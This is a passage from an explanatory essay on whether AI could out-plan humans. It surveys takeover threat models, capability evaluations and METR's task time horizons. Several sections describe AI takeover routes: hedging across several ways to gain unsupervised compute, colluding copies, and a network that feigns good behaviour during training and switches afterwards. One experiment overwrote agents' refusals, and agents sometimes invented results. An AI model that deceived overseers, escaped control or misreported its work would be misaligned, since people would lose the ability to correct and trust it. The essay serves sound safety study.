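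This depends on what counts as the true chance. Someone with better polling might correctly put the same candidate at 95%, which would bring the irreducible term down to about 0.05. The error is irreducible only relative to the available information. A superhuman planner ought to be good at finding information that others have missed.

Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They stress self-interest because subjects in some persuasion tests give up nothing, or only a £20 bonus that goes to charity. *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts both among their essay's predictions that have been falsified or soon will be. Even if both fail, their broader argument is also supported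 by their distinction between capability and power.

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. An AI can be extremely capable but have little power if it lacks access to accounts, machines and people. Bostrom is pessimistic about keeping a capable system from acquiring power, so his argument depends on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier, with ordinary engineering measures such as audits, minimal access rights and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set limit. Like Barak and Edelman, they compare AI with people who use AI, and they expect the two to be close in most areas.

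Both pairs of writers discuss chess, the obvious counterexample. Teams of a human and an engine could once beat engines alone. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since engines became much stronger with AlphaZero, presumably because the human would add nothing. If long-range strategy is like chess in this respect, the human chief executive becomes the weak part of the firm.

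### Acting without a forecast

A planner can also succeed without knowing what will happen. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would apply equally to humans, who carry out long projects in a chaotic world. It also points out that a chaotic system can become predictable under control. A double pendulum swings erratically when left alone, but a fast enough vibration holds it upright.

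Expert pinball players can't predict the ball many bounces ahead, so they try to keep it away from the most chaotic parts of the table. One reader, commenting on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, similarly describes control in general as staying out of situations that only a genius could handle. A machine could also react faster. AI Impacts notes that controlling the weather would require someone to adjust the inputs every day as new uncertainties grew.

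This kind of steering has a drawback for an AI attempting a takeover. A reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* observes that a chaotic system stops doing what its controller wants once the controller loses contact. An AI that has to keep intervening gives people more chances to notice it and more reason to think cutting it off would help. The classic covert phase would be easier if the AI could make a few early nudges and then wait, but chaos rules out that kind of plan.

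Hedging is another substitute for foresight. Suppose an AI has ten independent ways to obtain unsupervised computing power, each with a 10% chance of working. It can't tell which will succeed, but if it tries them all, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. If people detect one failure in five and shut the AI down when they do, trying them one at a time succeeds only about 34% of the time. Hedging works best when failures have few consequences, so opposition can make it much less effective.

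Plans for gaining power can also be simple. One commenter on *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* argues that an AI with no advantage in long-range planning would choose short plans in areas where it does have an advantage, such as breaking into computer networks. Vanessa Kosoy objects there that chaos erases the effect of starting conditions in systems that keep returning to the same range of states, as the weather does. But wealth and technology have kept growing, so an early advantage in them need not fade. Barak and Edelman reply that such a trend is predictable, but that a simple rule describes it about as well as a complicated one. Both could be right, because a plan to acquire resources and keep reinvesting them needs little sophistication and would still leave whoever followed it best with more power.

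AI Impacts concludes that the gap between humans and a superintelligence may be smaller than people assume, but that Barak and Edelman have not shown it to be close to zero. I think that is about right. Barak and Edelman's argument seriously weakens stories in which a superintelligence chooses a tone of voice that sets off a chain of events ending in secret weapons factories. It is much weaker against stories in which a planner gets feedback and corrects course, but such a planner gains its power from speed, access and persistence at least as much as from foresight.

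### Drexler's bounded services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questions whether anyone needs to build an AI strategist. Drexler expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited resources and time. One service might translate documents and another might design circuits, while others developed and tested new services. Together they could do what people want from a superintelligent agent, including improving AI, without any of them having a goal beyond its task.

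Planning could be a service too. Some systems would propose plans, others would look for flaws, and people would choose. Drexler thus accepts that planning could become superhuman and very valuable, which Barak and Edelman doubt. He separates how deeply a system plans from how broad its goals are, so the risk no longer comes mainly from a machine pursuing its own aims for the future. He does not think this makes AI safe, since people could misuse the services.

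Critics thought pressure towards longer tasks would erode the boundaries. At each boundary, a person has to check the last job and specify the next one, which takes time and money. Gwern Branwen had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act for themselves would outcompete those that only advise, partly because they needn't wait for people and partly because they can learn from actions they choose. In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), Richard Ngo gave the example of running a company, which takes too long for an AI to learn by trial and error. He expected AIs to learn general skills on other tasks and apply them to this one. That would avoid much of the training obstacle Barak and Edelman raised, because the AI wouldn't need thousands of rewarded attempts at the long job itself.

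Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this pressure, calling it an "ever-present temptation" to have AI do larger tasks from end to end. They expect the resulting loss of control to discourage companies from doing so, since an AI that makes too many mistakes is bad for business. But this deterrent works only if failures show up early enough to act on. A company whose AI performs well for years has little commercial reason to give it shorter tasks, regardless of how the AI would behave in a crisis.

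### Numbers in place of genius

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* (2022) still argues that AI could take over, but without assuming a superhuman strategist. Karnofsky assumes AIs roughly as capable as people and asks how many there would be. Training a large model takes vastly more computation than running it, so he estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. If training takes 10³⁰ operations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, a copy uses about 3 × 10²¹ operations in a year, so the computation used for training could run roughly 300 million copies for that long.

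Such a population of AI copies could earn money, hack into systems, recruit human helpers and set up computers somewhere that people couldn't easily reach. None of this requires a plan beyond human ability. Karnofsky relies on the number of copies rather than superior planning, and he assumes that they share an aim hostile to people and cooperate on it.

The risk depends mostly on the premise that the copies would cooperate with each other. Copies of one model may well have similar goals and little reason to betray each other. But they would start out on computers that their developers own, mostly doing assigned work, and the developers could set some copies to watch the others. Whether this monitoring helps depends on whether the watchers share the hostile aim. A large number of honest copies would strengthen the human side as much as the same number of hostile copies would threaten it.

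### Losing control by degrees

Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes two gradual failures. In the first, AI becomes very good at achieving whatever people can measure. Police want to prevent crime but can measure only reported crime, so a system trained to reduce reported crime may learn to suppress reports. Companies, investors and voters also want things they can't measure directly, and each fix relies on another measurement. Eventually, human reasoning can't compete with AI systems optimizing for the wrong targets, and people lose the ability to change society's course.

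Christiano's argument relies not on better planning but on the premise that important goals are harder to measure than their substitutes, while society comes to depend on systems trained on the substitutes. The AIs that Barak and Edelman find reassuring, which produce work people can evaluate on its own terms, are close to the ones that worry Christiano. Their argument that such systems won't form a plan to seize power doesn't rule out this failure, because it can happen without any system having such a plan. It would help if people could check the work thoroughly enough to notice when the measurements no longer matched what they wanted.

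Christiano's second failure involves more strategy than his first. Training selects among many patterns of behaviour, some of which may favour gaining influence. Systems with those patterns would behave well as long as good behaviour was the best way to spread. Later, during a war, a natural disaster or some other shock, many might fail together, faster than people could replace them. This failure requires selection and widespread dependence on AI rather than a master plan, although the systems must still understand when good behaviour helps them spread.

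*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a risk that does not depend on AI wanting power. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, buy, create, pay taxes and fight. A government that relies on taxing its citizens has more reason to keep them productive and reasonably content than one that relies on oil revenue. If AI does most of the work, governments and companies lose much of their reason to serve people, even if every AI does what its owner asks.

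Voting and consumer choice would remain, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to weaken too. Companies that keep people in important roles lose to those that don't, and the winners can spend their money on changing the law. AI-made culture can then make the new arrangement seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues replace planning with the premises that people have influence largely because they are useful, and that competition will remove this usefulness faster than people can secure their influence by other means.

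The Singapore Consensus calls this passive loss of control and distinguishes it from the active kind. It gives people much more time to respond than Bostrom's sudden strike does. People have sometimes protected those who contribute little to the economy, for example through pensions, but pensioners have votes, savings and working relatives. The argument therefore depends on whether people can agree to keep power in human hands even though each company and country gains by giving some of it away.

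## From a superpower to a capability that can be tested

Christiano's first failure scenario and the gradual disempowerment argument don't rely on a premise about how well AI can plan. Other writers kept that premise but weakened it. Bostrom's argument required an AI that could plan better than the rest of civilization. Several arguments published between 2020 and 2024 required only an AI that could beat the best humans at something important, or one that could handle long plans at all. A weaker premise is easier to believe and test, but it proves less, because an AI that plans only as well as its opponents may lose to them.

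### Ngo's six traits

Richard Ngo wrote *AGI safety from first principles* in 2020 because he thought the early arguments for AI risk fitted modern machine learning poorly and the newer ones were scattered and brief. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual work. According to the summary *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles*, the first two of Ngo's four premises are that we will build AIs much more intelligent than humans and that those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals. Bostrom's strategizing superpower combined great ability with distant goals, but Ngo argues for each separately.

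He then divides goal-directed agency into six traits:

- self-awareness, which means understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour has effects there
- planning, which means considering many possible sequences of actions, including long ones
- consequentialism, which means choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes
- scale, which means taking account of effects that are far away or far in the future
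- coherence, which means that all its parts work towards the plan it judged best
- flexibility, which means changing the plan when circumstances change

Each trait comes in degrees, and an AI can have a lot of one and little of another. Our repair agent is flexible, because it reacts to every failed test, but its plans are short and nothing beyond the session affects its choices. Ngo's "planning" and "scale" correspond roughly to planning depth and goal scope.

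Ngo thought training would have to select for these traits, and that they would not appear automatically as AI became more intelligent. He could imagine a language model that had none of the six traits but answered questions no human could. But he expected commercial pressure towards more agentic systems, because they would be more useful. Training in competition with other agents would also favour more agentic systems, since it rewards whichever agent considers more plans over a longer period than its rivals.

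He also questioned whether taking over requires long-range strategy. Humans came to dominate the planet without anyone strategising over centuries. Many individuals expanded their influence a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further. A population of AIs might gain power in the same piecemeal way, though people would have some chance of noticing, whereas other animals never understood what humans were doing.

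### Carlsmith's three properties

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) breaks the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. People will be able to build a certain kind of AI system at a feasible cost (1) and will have strong incentives to do so (2). It will be much harder to build versions that never seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to use (3). Some of the systems in use will seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage (4). Their power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (5), and that will be an existential catastrophe (6).

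The kind of system in question has three properties:

- *Advanced capability.* The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power when done very well. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
- *Agentic planning.* The system makes plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world, and carries them out.
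- *Strategic awareness.* The models it plans with are good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and its surroundings.

Strategy is only one of the tasks that count towards the first property. An AI could qualify through research and hacking while being no better at strategy than an ordinary person.

Carlsmith sets a low bar for agentic planning. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and some self-driving cars meet it, but a thermostat does not. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't meet it either, because it isn't using the plan to choose its own actions. Carlsmith does not require long-term objectives or assume that outsiders can easily tell whether a system is planning.

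For strategic awareness, he suggests questions such as what would happen if the system had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The system should be able to answer about as well as humans can, and it has to use that knowledge when it plans. AlphaGo fails because it models only the Go board. The repair agent might answer both questions well in conversation, but it doesn't use the answers when it plans software fixes.

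Carlsmith gave less weight than some earlier writers to rapid self-improvement and to a single AI dominating the world. Bostrom's step from a lead to control of the world becomes premise (5), which has its own probability and allows many systems to take power between them. Carlsmith put the chance of premise (1) at 65% and the chance of all six at about 5%, which implies about 8% for the other five together, given the first. In May 2022 he raised the 5% to more than 10%. He called the original estimate highly unstable, so the numbers are most useful for showing that most of his doubt was about what happens after such systems become possible.

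Carlsmith still treats power-seeking AI as an opponent. He contrasts it with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to avoid being cleaned up. He is, however, more cautious than Bostrom about the comparison with gorillas. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet never controlled the fate of mice.

His definition deliberately includes some systems too weak to threaten anyone. He had not heard of a capability threshold both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubted that one exists. If he is right, a test for his three properties could show that a system deserves serious attention, but not that it could defeat us.

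### How training might produce a planner

Neither Ngo nor Carlsmith had tied the premise closely to experiments on neural networks. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann tried to do that in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2024, first posted in 2022). They assume that developers train a large network on a great deal of data and then adjust it with rewards based on human feedback. They define a network as planning towards goals if it represents outcomes it could influence and which actions would lead to them, and consistently uses these representations to choose actions that lead to outcomes it favours.

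In the arXiv version of the paper, Ngo and colleagues word the definition more briefly and illustrate it with PlaNet, an agent that has a separate learned model for each part of the job. PlaNet estimates the current state of its environment and generates many sequences of actions, each covering a fixed number of steps, called its planning depth. It predicts where each sequence would lead, estimates the total reward along the way, and uses these estimates to refine its plan.

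A single large network has no separate parts to inspect, so any planning would be implicit in its internal workings. Researchers had found some of the ingredients of planning. A network trained to play Capture the Flag in a first-person shooter had neurons that responded when an opponent took its flag, and AlphaZero had learned human chess concepts such as king safety. In simpler settings, there was stronger evidence that networks planned without being built to. But Ngo and colleagues called it an open question how much existing networks planned in this way.

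They expected more planning because it is useful, particularly for long tasks. They thought developers would design networks that could support planning, and training would then favour networks that planned. This reasoning links task length to the planning premise, but it is a prediction of what training will produce, not a measurement.

On goal scope, they argue that an AI able to do well on unfamiliar tasks will probably have goals that carry over to unfamiliar situations. They cite InstructGPT, which learned to follow instructions in English and also followed them in French. This is thin support for long-term goals, because following the same kind of request in another language is very different from starting to care about what happens next year. Barak and Edelman could accept the French result without accepting that AI will develop long-term goals. A better reason to expect such goals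 is that developers may train AI directly on long, ambitious tasks, such as running organisations or outcompeting rivals.

In their account, deception requires surprisingly little planning ability. Suppose training always rewards action A, but the network's goal favours action B. If the network considers only the immediate result, it takes B, and training changes it until it takes A. If it looks further ahead, it takes A throughout training to protect its goal from being changed, then switches to B once training ends. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn, but it doesn't require superhuman strategic ability. The network has to look past the end of training and understand its own situation, but it doesn't have to out-plan anyone unless its developers are looking for this behaviour.

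Ngo and colleagues tested this understanding in GPT-4, which correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about topics such as its own architecture and training. It also made no errors in judging whether news articles could have been in its training data. They ran no comparable test of whether it would plan around that knowledge.

### One entry in a list of nine

In 2023, researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations proposed testing new models for abilities that could contribute to a disaster. Their paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), lists nine, including long-horizon planning. A model has this ability if it can make plans with many interdependent steps, within and across many fields, and adapt them sensibly to unexpected obstacles or adversaries. It should also apply this skill in new settings without relying heavily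 on trial and error.

The repair agent would do poorly on that last condition because it works largely by trial and error. It has also never faced an adversary. An agent could complete very long tasks and still lack much of what this entry describes.

Other parts of Bostrom's strategizing superpower appear elsewhere in the list. Political strategy, a separate entry, covers the planning and understanding of people that an actor needs to gain influence among many others. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that a model might show this ability by scoring highly in forecasting competitions about world affairs. Deception, situational awareness, persuasion, hacking, weapons, AI development and self-proliferation also have their own entries. None of the nine entries requires the model to exceed all of humanity, or even the best human.

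Tests of dangerous capabilities check whether a model could do extreme harm, and "alignment evaluations" check whether it would, for example by pursuing long-term goals that nobody gave it. As a rule of thumb, developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that its goals were bad. A terrorist could supply the goal, and people or other AI systems could supply some of the missing abilities, so the model itself might not have to do the planning.

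"Extreme" can mean tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which is far less severe than the takeover Bostrom describes. This is partly why causing extreme harm doesn't require a superpower.

Researchers had already begun testing for some of the nine capabilities. ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, was testing self-proliferation, OpenAI had tested hacking, and Google DeepMind was studying manipulation with a game in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. Shevlane and colleagues describe no test for long-horizon planning, but they ask for evaluations that cover a wide range of difficulty and ideally produce a number, so that researchers can see when a model is approaching a danger threshold.

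### Cohen and colleagues' case for a ban

A test of planning ability is much less useful if the best planners can game it. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) focus on long-term planning agents, AI systems that plan towards goals over long periods. They argue that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable ones. They propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Cohen worked, summed up the problem in its own *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) as that of "AI systems that cannot be safely tested".

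Shevlane and colleagues had also warned that a model might behave well only during an evaluation, and gave this as one reason not to rely on behaviour alone. They would still let a developer use a highly dangerous model if there were very strong controls and very strong assurance about its behaviour. Cohen and colleagues think testing cannot provide that assurance for the most capable planners, and conclude that nobody should build them.

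The ban needs a way to decide which agents are "sufficiently capable" before they exist. Controlling resources such as computing power avoids the need to test a finished agent, but those resources only roughly predict how well a system will plan. It is also hard to say when someone has built a planning agent. A company might train a language model to answer questions, and a customer might later put the model in a loop with tools and give it a goal for the next five years.

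*Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents based on the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. An inspector can observe such a sequence more easily than a plan. But the simple trading program from our earlier comparison can perform thousands of actions without supervision or planning.

### Whom the AI has to out-plan

| Work | What the AI can do | Whom it must out-plan | How one could test for it |
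|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opposition | The rest of civilization | No obvious test short of a real contest |
| *AGI safety from first principles*, 2020 | Consider many plans, including long ones, and adapt them | Nobody in particular, though a separate premise makes the AI much more intelligent than humans | Assess each of the six traits separately |
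| Carlsmith, 2021 | Plan with an understanding of what power would bring | The best humans, if strategy is among the tasks it excels at | Compare it with top experts, and see whether its plans use what it knows about power |
| Ngo and colleagues, 2022–2024 | Choose actions by predicting which outcomes they lead to | Nobody in particular | Look inside the network for outcomes, predictions and plans |
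| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | Make long plans and adapt them to obstacles or adversaries | Nobody in particular | Set unfamiliar tasks that have many steps, an opponent and few second chances |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2024 | Plan over the long term, "sufficiently" capably | The people trying to control it | They expect tests to miss the danger, and would control resources instead |

Most of the tests in the last column follow from the definitions, and the works seldom state them. The tests become easier to run as the definitions stop comparing AI with humanity, because researchers can give an AI a fifty-step puzzle but can't arrange a contest between it and civilization.

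Whether an AI can evade control depends on who is trying to control it and how hard they try. An AI as good as the best human strategists might fail against governments that employ many such people, while a mediocre planner might escape from a careless company. The premises therefore don't form a simple scale from strong to weak. Bostrom assumed an answer to the question of control when he compared the AI with civilization, but anyone arguing from a weaker premise has to establish the answer case by case.

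### Planning in official documents

Official documents now use the weaker premise. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 includes planning in its description of an AI agent. The 2026 edition lists long-term planning, evading oversight and preventing countermeasures as requirements for loss of control. This is closer to Bostrom, because together these abilities cover much of what a strategizing superpower is for. But the AI has to overcome only the people who respond, so it needs less skill if they are slow or disorganised.

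The European Union's voluntary code has a more practical purpose. Its safety chapter gives developers one way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act, according to the chairs' statement on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act site. Developers who sign the code have to identify systemic risks before major decisions, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that loss of control is one of four risks that require particular attention, a group that also includes cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The code's definition of loss of control doesn't mention planning, so it covers both an AI that schemes for years and one that people can't stop for a more ordinary reason.

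Some of the people who worked on these documents also wrote the research papers. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both the Shevlane and the Cohen papers. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and he led one of the working groups behind the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Markus Anderljung, another of Shevlane's co-authors, was a vice-chair. Their involvement helps explain why the idea of testing for dangerous capabilities reached official documents so quickly. It also makes the agreement between these sources weaker evidence than if separate groups had reached it independently.

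The idea is still current. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) cites Shevlane and colleagues and recommends evaluating sustained planning along with tool use, work under reduced supervision and performance in unfamiliar conditions. It also says assessment should continue after release, because new tools or responsibilities can make earlier findings incomplete.

### Twelve tasks and four agents in 2023

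The first attempt to test for abilities of this kind used models from early 2023, so its results are now out of date. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested how close agents were to "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI capable of this could make money, use it to get more computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and recognise when a strategy was failing and try another. The definition did not require the AI to escape from its developer, because somebody might steal or leak the model.

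Kinniment and colleagues built four language-model agents. Two used the public version of GPT-4, one used a pre-release version, and one used Anthropic's Claude. Each agent tried the same 12 tasks once. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a set of files to obtaining a student's login details with a phishing email. The student had agreed to this, and the testers intercepted the messages.

The experiment tested what the agents could do, regardless of whether they were inclined to do it. When an agent refused a task, the testers replaced its refusal with a statement that it would make a plan, and let it continue. They also supplied the motive. The simplest agent's standing instructions set its ultimate goal as gaining and keeping control of as many resources as possible, and described the model as "a capable strategist, writer, and programmer".

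The agents succeeded in nine of the 48 runs. All four agents found the password, two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an Austrian election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the most-read BBC articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included setting up a Bitcoin wallet and counting the dogs in a picture.

In one phishing attempt, an agent took more than a hundred actions across more than a dozen subtasks. It researched a different person with the same name as the student. Then it tried to copy the university's login page from its own written summary of the page, and the result would not have fooled anyone. A security check deterred it from using one web-hosting company, and it got stuck clicking the wrong element on another company's site. Another agent, tasked with making sure its own software always restarted after a failure, wrote a command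 that would have shut that software down if it had really been running there.

Agents often proposed plausible plans and carried out many individual steps. They recovered from some mistakes, especially when an error message explained the problem, but they consistently failed to overcome difficulties in complex tasks. They repeated failing commands, invented results and misjudged the causes of errors. More than half of one agent's uncompleted tasks ended in a loop. The phishing plan was sound enough in outline: research the target, write a convincing email, build a fake page and put it online. The agent failed because of errors it made while carrying out the plan, and a test of the written plan alone would have missed them.

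Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the four agents were far from being able to replicate and adapt on their own. They chose tasks they thought were easier than replicating and adapting in the real world, so failure was good evidence that the agents lacked the ability, but success would have been much weaker evidence that they had it. They also warned that the results could not rule out the ability in the next generation of models, because better tools, extra training or larger models might each change the outcome.

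The scoring made forecasting especially hard. If every agent fails eight tasks out of 12, the score doesn't show whether the next model will complete one of them or all eight. Kinniment and colleagues wanted more tasks, including some where performance improved continuously as models grew, so that researchers could extrapolate the trend. They still needed a common scale for tasks as different as finding a password and running a phishing attack. One candidate was human working time, which Ngo proposed that same year as a way to grade AI systems.

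## How a task time horizon is defined, calculated and read

Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts very different jobs on one scale with no natural upper limit. A test that counts correct answers stops being informative once models answer nearly every question correctly, but testers can in principle keep adding longer tasks. METR built its time horizon on this idea in 2025, after two earlier proposals that sound similar but measure something else.

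### Horizons before METR

The researcher Ajeya Cotra used "horizon length" in a 2020 report on when AI might transform the world. She used it for the amount of experience a model needs during training, on average, before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, so its horizon is about a second. A model that learned only from whether its companies survived might have a horizon of years. In her calculation, the computation needed for training rises roughly in proportion to horizon length.

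*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's method, lists Cotra's framework among earlier work on forecasting AI. But Cotra's horizon concerns how much training a skill requires, while METR's concerns what a finished system can do. A model might have a long METR horizon even if it was trained only on short exercises with quick feedback. Ngo expected roughly this when he suggested that an AI could learn general skills on other tasks and then use them to run a company.

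Ngo's own 2023 proposal is closer to METR's. He called a system a "*t*-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most intellectual tasks when the experts have time *t* to do them. His examples use increasing values of *t*, and METR's tasks cover some of the same durations.

| Human time | Ngo's examples | A task in METR's suite |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Recognise objects in a picture | Pick out the shell script from four file names (3 seconds) |
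| A minute | Look up a fact | Find a simple fact on Wikipedia (1 minute) |
| An hour | Sit an exam, write a short article | Work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, and write the program (56 minutes) |
| A day | Negotiate a business deal, develop an app | Make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster (8 hours) |
| A month | Found a start-up, supervise a large project | None in the original suite |

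Ngo's range of tasks includes negotiating and supervising, while METR's tasks almost all involve software. His standard is also much stricter. A *t*-AGI has to beat most experts at most tasks, whereas a system reaches a given METR horizon by succeeding about half the time on one family of technical tasks. On that evidence, a model with a five-hour time horizon is far from being a five-hour AGI.

### Timing the humans

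Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between one minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each about eight hours long. To measure models from before 2023, the team wrote 66 tasks that take a person 30 seconds or less, such as guessing which of four files contains a password. They wrote these before seeing any AI attempt them, so they could not pick questions that suited a particular model.

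A program scores every task. Many tasks allow only success or failure. Others produce a score between 0 and 1, and the team chose a threshold for success on those tasks.

Next, METR timed people on the tasks, in more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours altogether. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, usually gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one engineer takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half. This keeps one very slow attempt from dominating, and it suits a scale on which every doubling counts the same.

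People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. According to the blog post *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the others failed because the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer, or ran out of time after eight hours. Leaving out these attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because someone who gave up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish.

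Lack of context, by contrast, lengthens the measured times. The people METR hires have never seen the code before, so METR thinks its times overestimate what an expert would need in a normal job. When Kwa and colleagues compared times on some jobs from METR's own software, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At those ratios, our 16-hour repair might take the engineer who wrote the program about one to three hours. METR therefore suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

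In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human sample is "exceedingly small" and biased, and consists of the researchers' peers. This is a serious problem for anyone who takes a horizon of, say, two hours literally. It matters less for the growth rate, as long as the errors are proportionally similar at every task length. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. The trend would be wrong if the proportional errors grew with task length, for instance if METR timed the one-hour tasks correctly but overestimated the 20-hour ones.

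### Fitting the curve

METR then gives the same tasks to an AI agent. METR first tries the model on a small practice set to choose a suitable scaffold and fix spurious failures. On the main set, the agent makes six independent attempts at each task, within limits on time and text, for a total of roughly a thousand runs per model.

The results are a long list of successes and failures on tasks of known length. METR fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The predicted probability of success on a task of length *t* is

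*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*))).

*H* is the agent's 50% time horizon. If the task is exactly that long, the two logarithms cancel, the exponent is zero, and *p* is one half. The number *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted *H* and *b* are the values that best match the agent's record.

The method borrows from exam research, in which psychologists infer the difficulty of each question and the ability of each pupil from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Kwa and colleagues instead take difficulty from human working time, and use the curve to find the agent's ability. They also reduce the weight of large groups of similar tasks. Someone who can write a program to make a three-by-three crossword can probably manage a five-by-five one, so a dozen crossword tasks shouldn't count as a dozen separate pieces of evidence.

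METR's 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that these horizons were roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizons and grew at a similar rate.

### Claude Opus 4.5, worked through

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has 50% and 80% horizons that are far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on METR's original suite, its 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes (289 minutes) and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes.

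These two figures are enough to recover the whole curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, which is 3.42 doublings. So

*b* = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.405.

Now take a task of 16 hours, or 960 minutes, like the repair job. It is 1.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes, so the exponent in the formula is 0.405 × 1.73, or about 0.70, and

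*p* = 1 / (1 + e^0.70) ≈ 0.33.

The curve predicts success on about a third of such tasks. The same calculation gives the rest of the profile.

| Task length | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

With this value of *b*, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third, so success declines gradually, with no sudden drop at the 289-minute horizon. The agent already fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks, and it still completes some that are several times longer than its horizon. The 22% in the last row needs extra caution because it comes purely from extending the curve; the original suite had no tasks longer than about 30 hours.

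The slope also changes how two models compare. Suppose another agent has the same 50% horizon as Opus 4.5, 289 minutes, but the more typical ratio of five between its 50% and 80% horizons. Its 80% horizon would be 58 minutes, more than twice that of Opus 4.5, but its predicted success rate on 16-hour tasks would be only 26%. Which agent is more capable depends on whether one needs reliable work on short tasks or occasional success on long ones. The Decoder similarly noted from the published figures that Opus 4.5 had about the same 80% horizon as older models and excelled mainly on longer tasks.

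Calculated with the same formula, Opus 4.5's 99% horizon would be about seven seconds, which is not believable. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If the scoring program wrongly rejects correct answers on 2% of tasks, even a perfect agent can't reach 99%.

### Half of the tasks, or half of the attempts

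A 50% success rate could mean that an agent can do half of the tasks every time, or that it has a 50% chance on each one. METR found something in between for OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

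This matters a lot when an agent can retry. Suppose Opus 4.5 gets three attempts at a 16-hour task. If each attempt has an independent 33% chance of success, it will succeed at least once about 70% of the time. But if it can reliably do a third of such tasks and can't do the others at all, three attempts are no better than one. The horizon is the same in both cases. For GPT-5, retries would presumably help with the third of tasks where its results were mixed and do little for the third it always failed.

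### Neither running time nor a share of jobs

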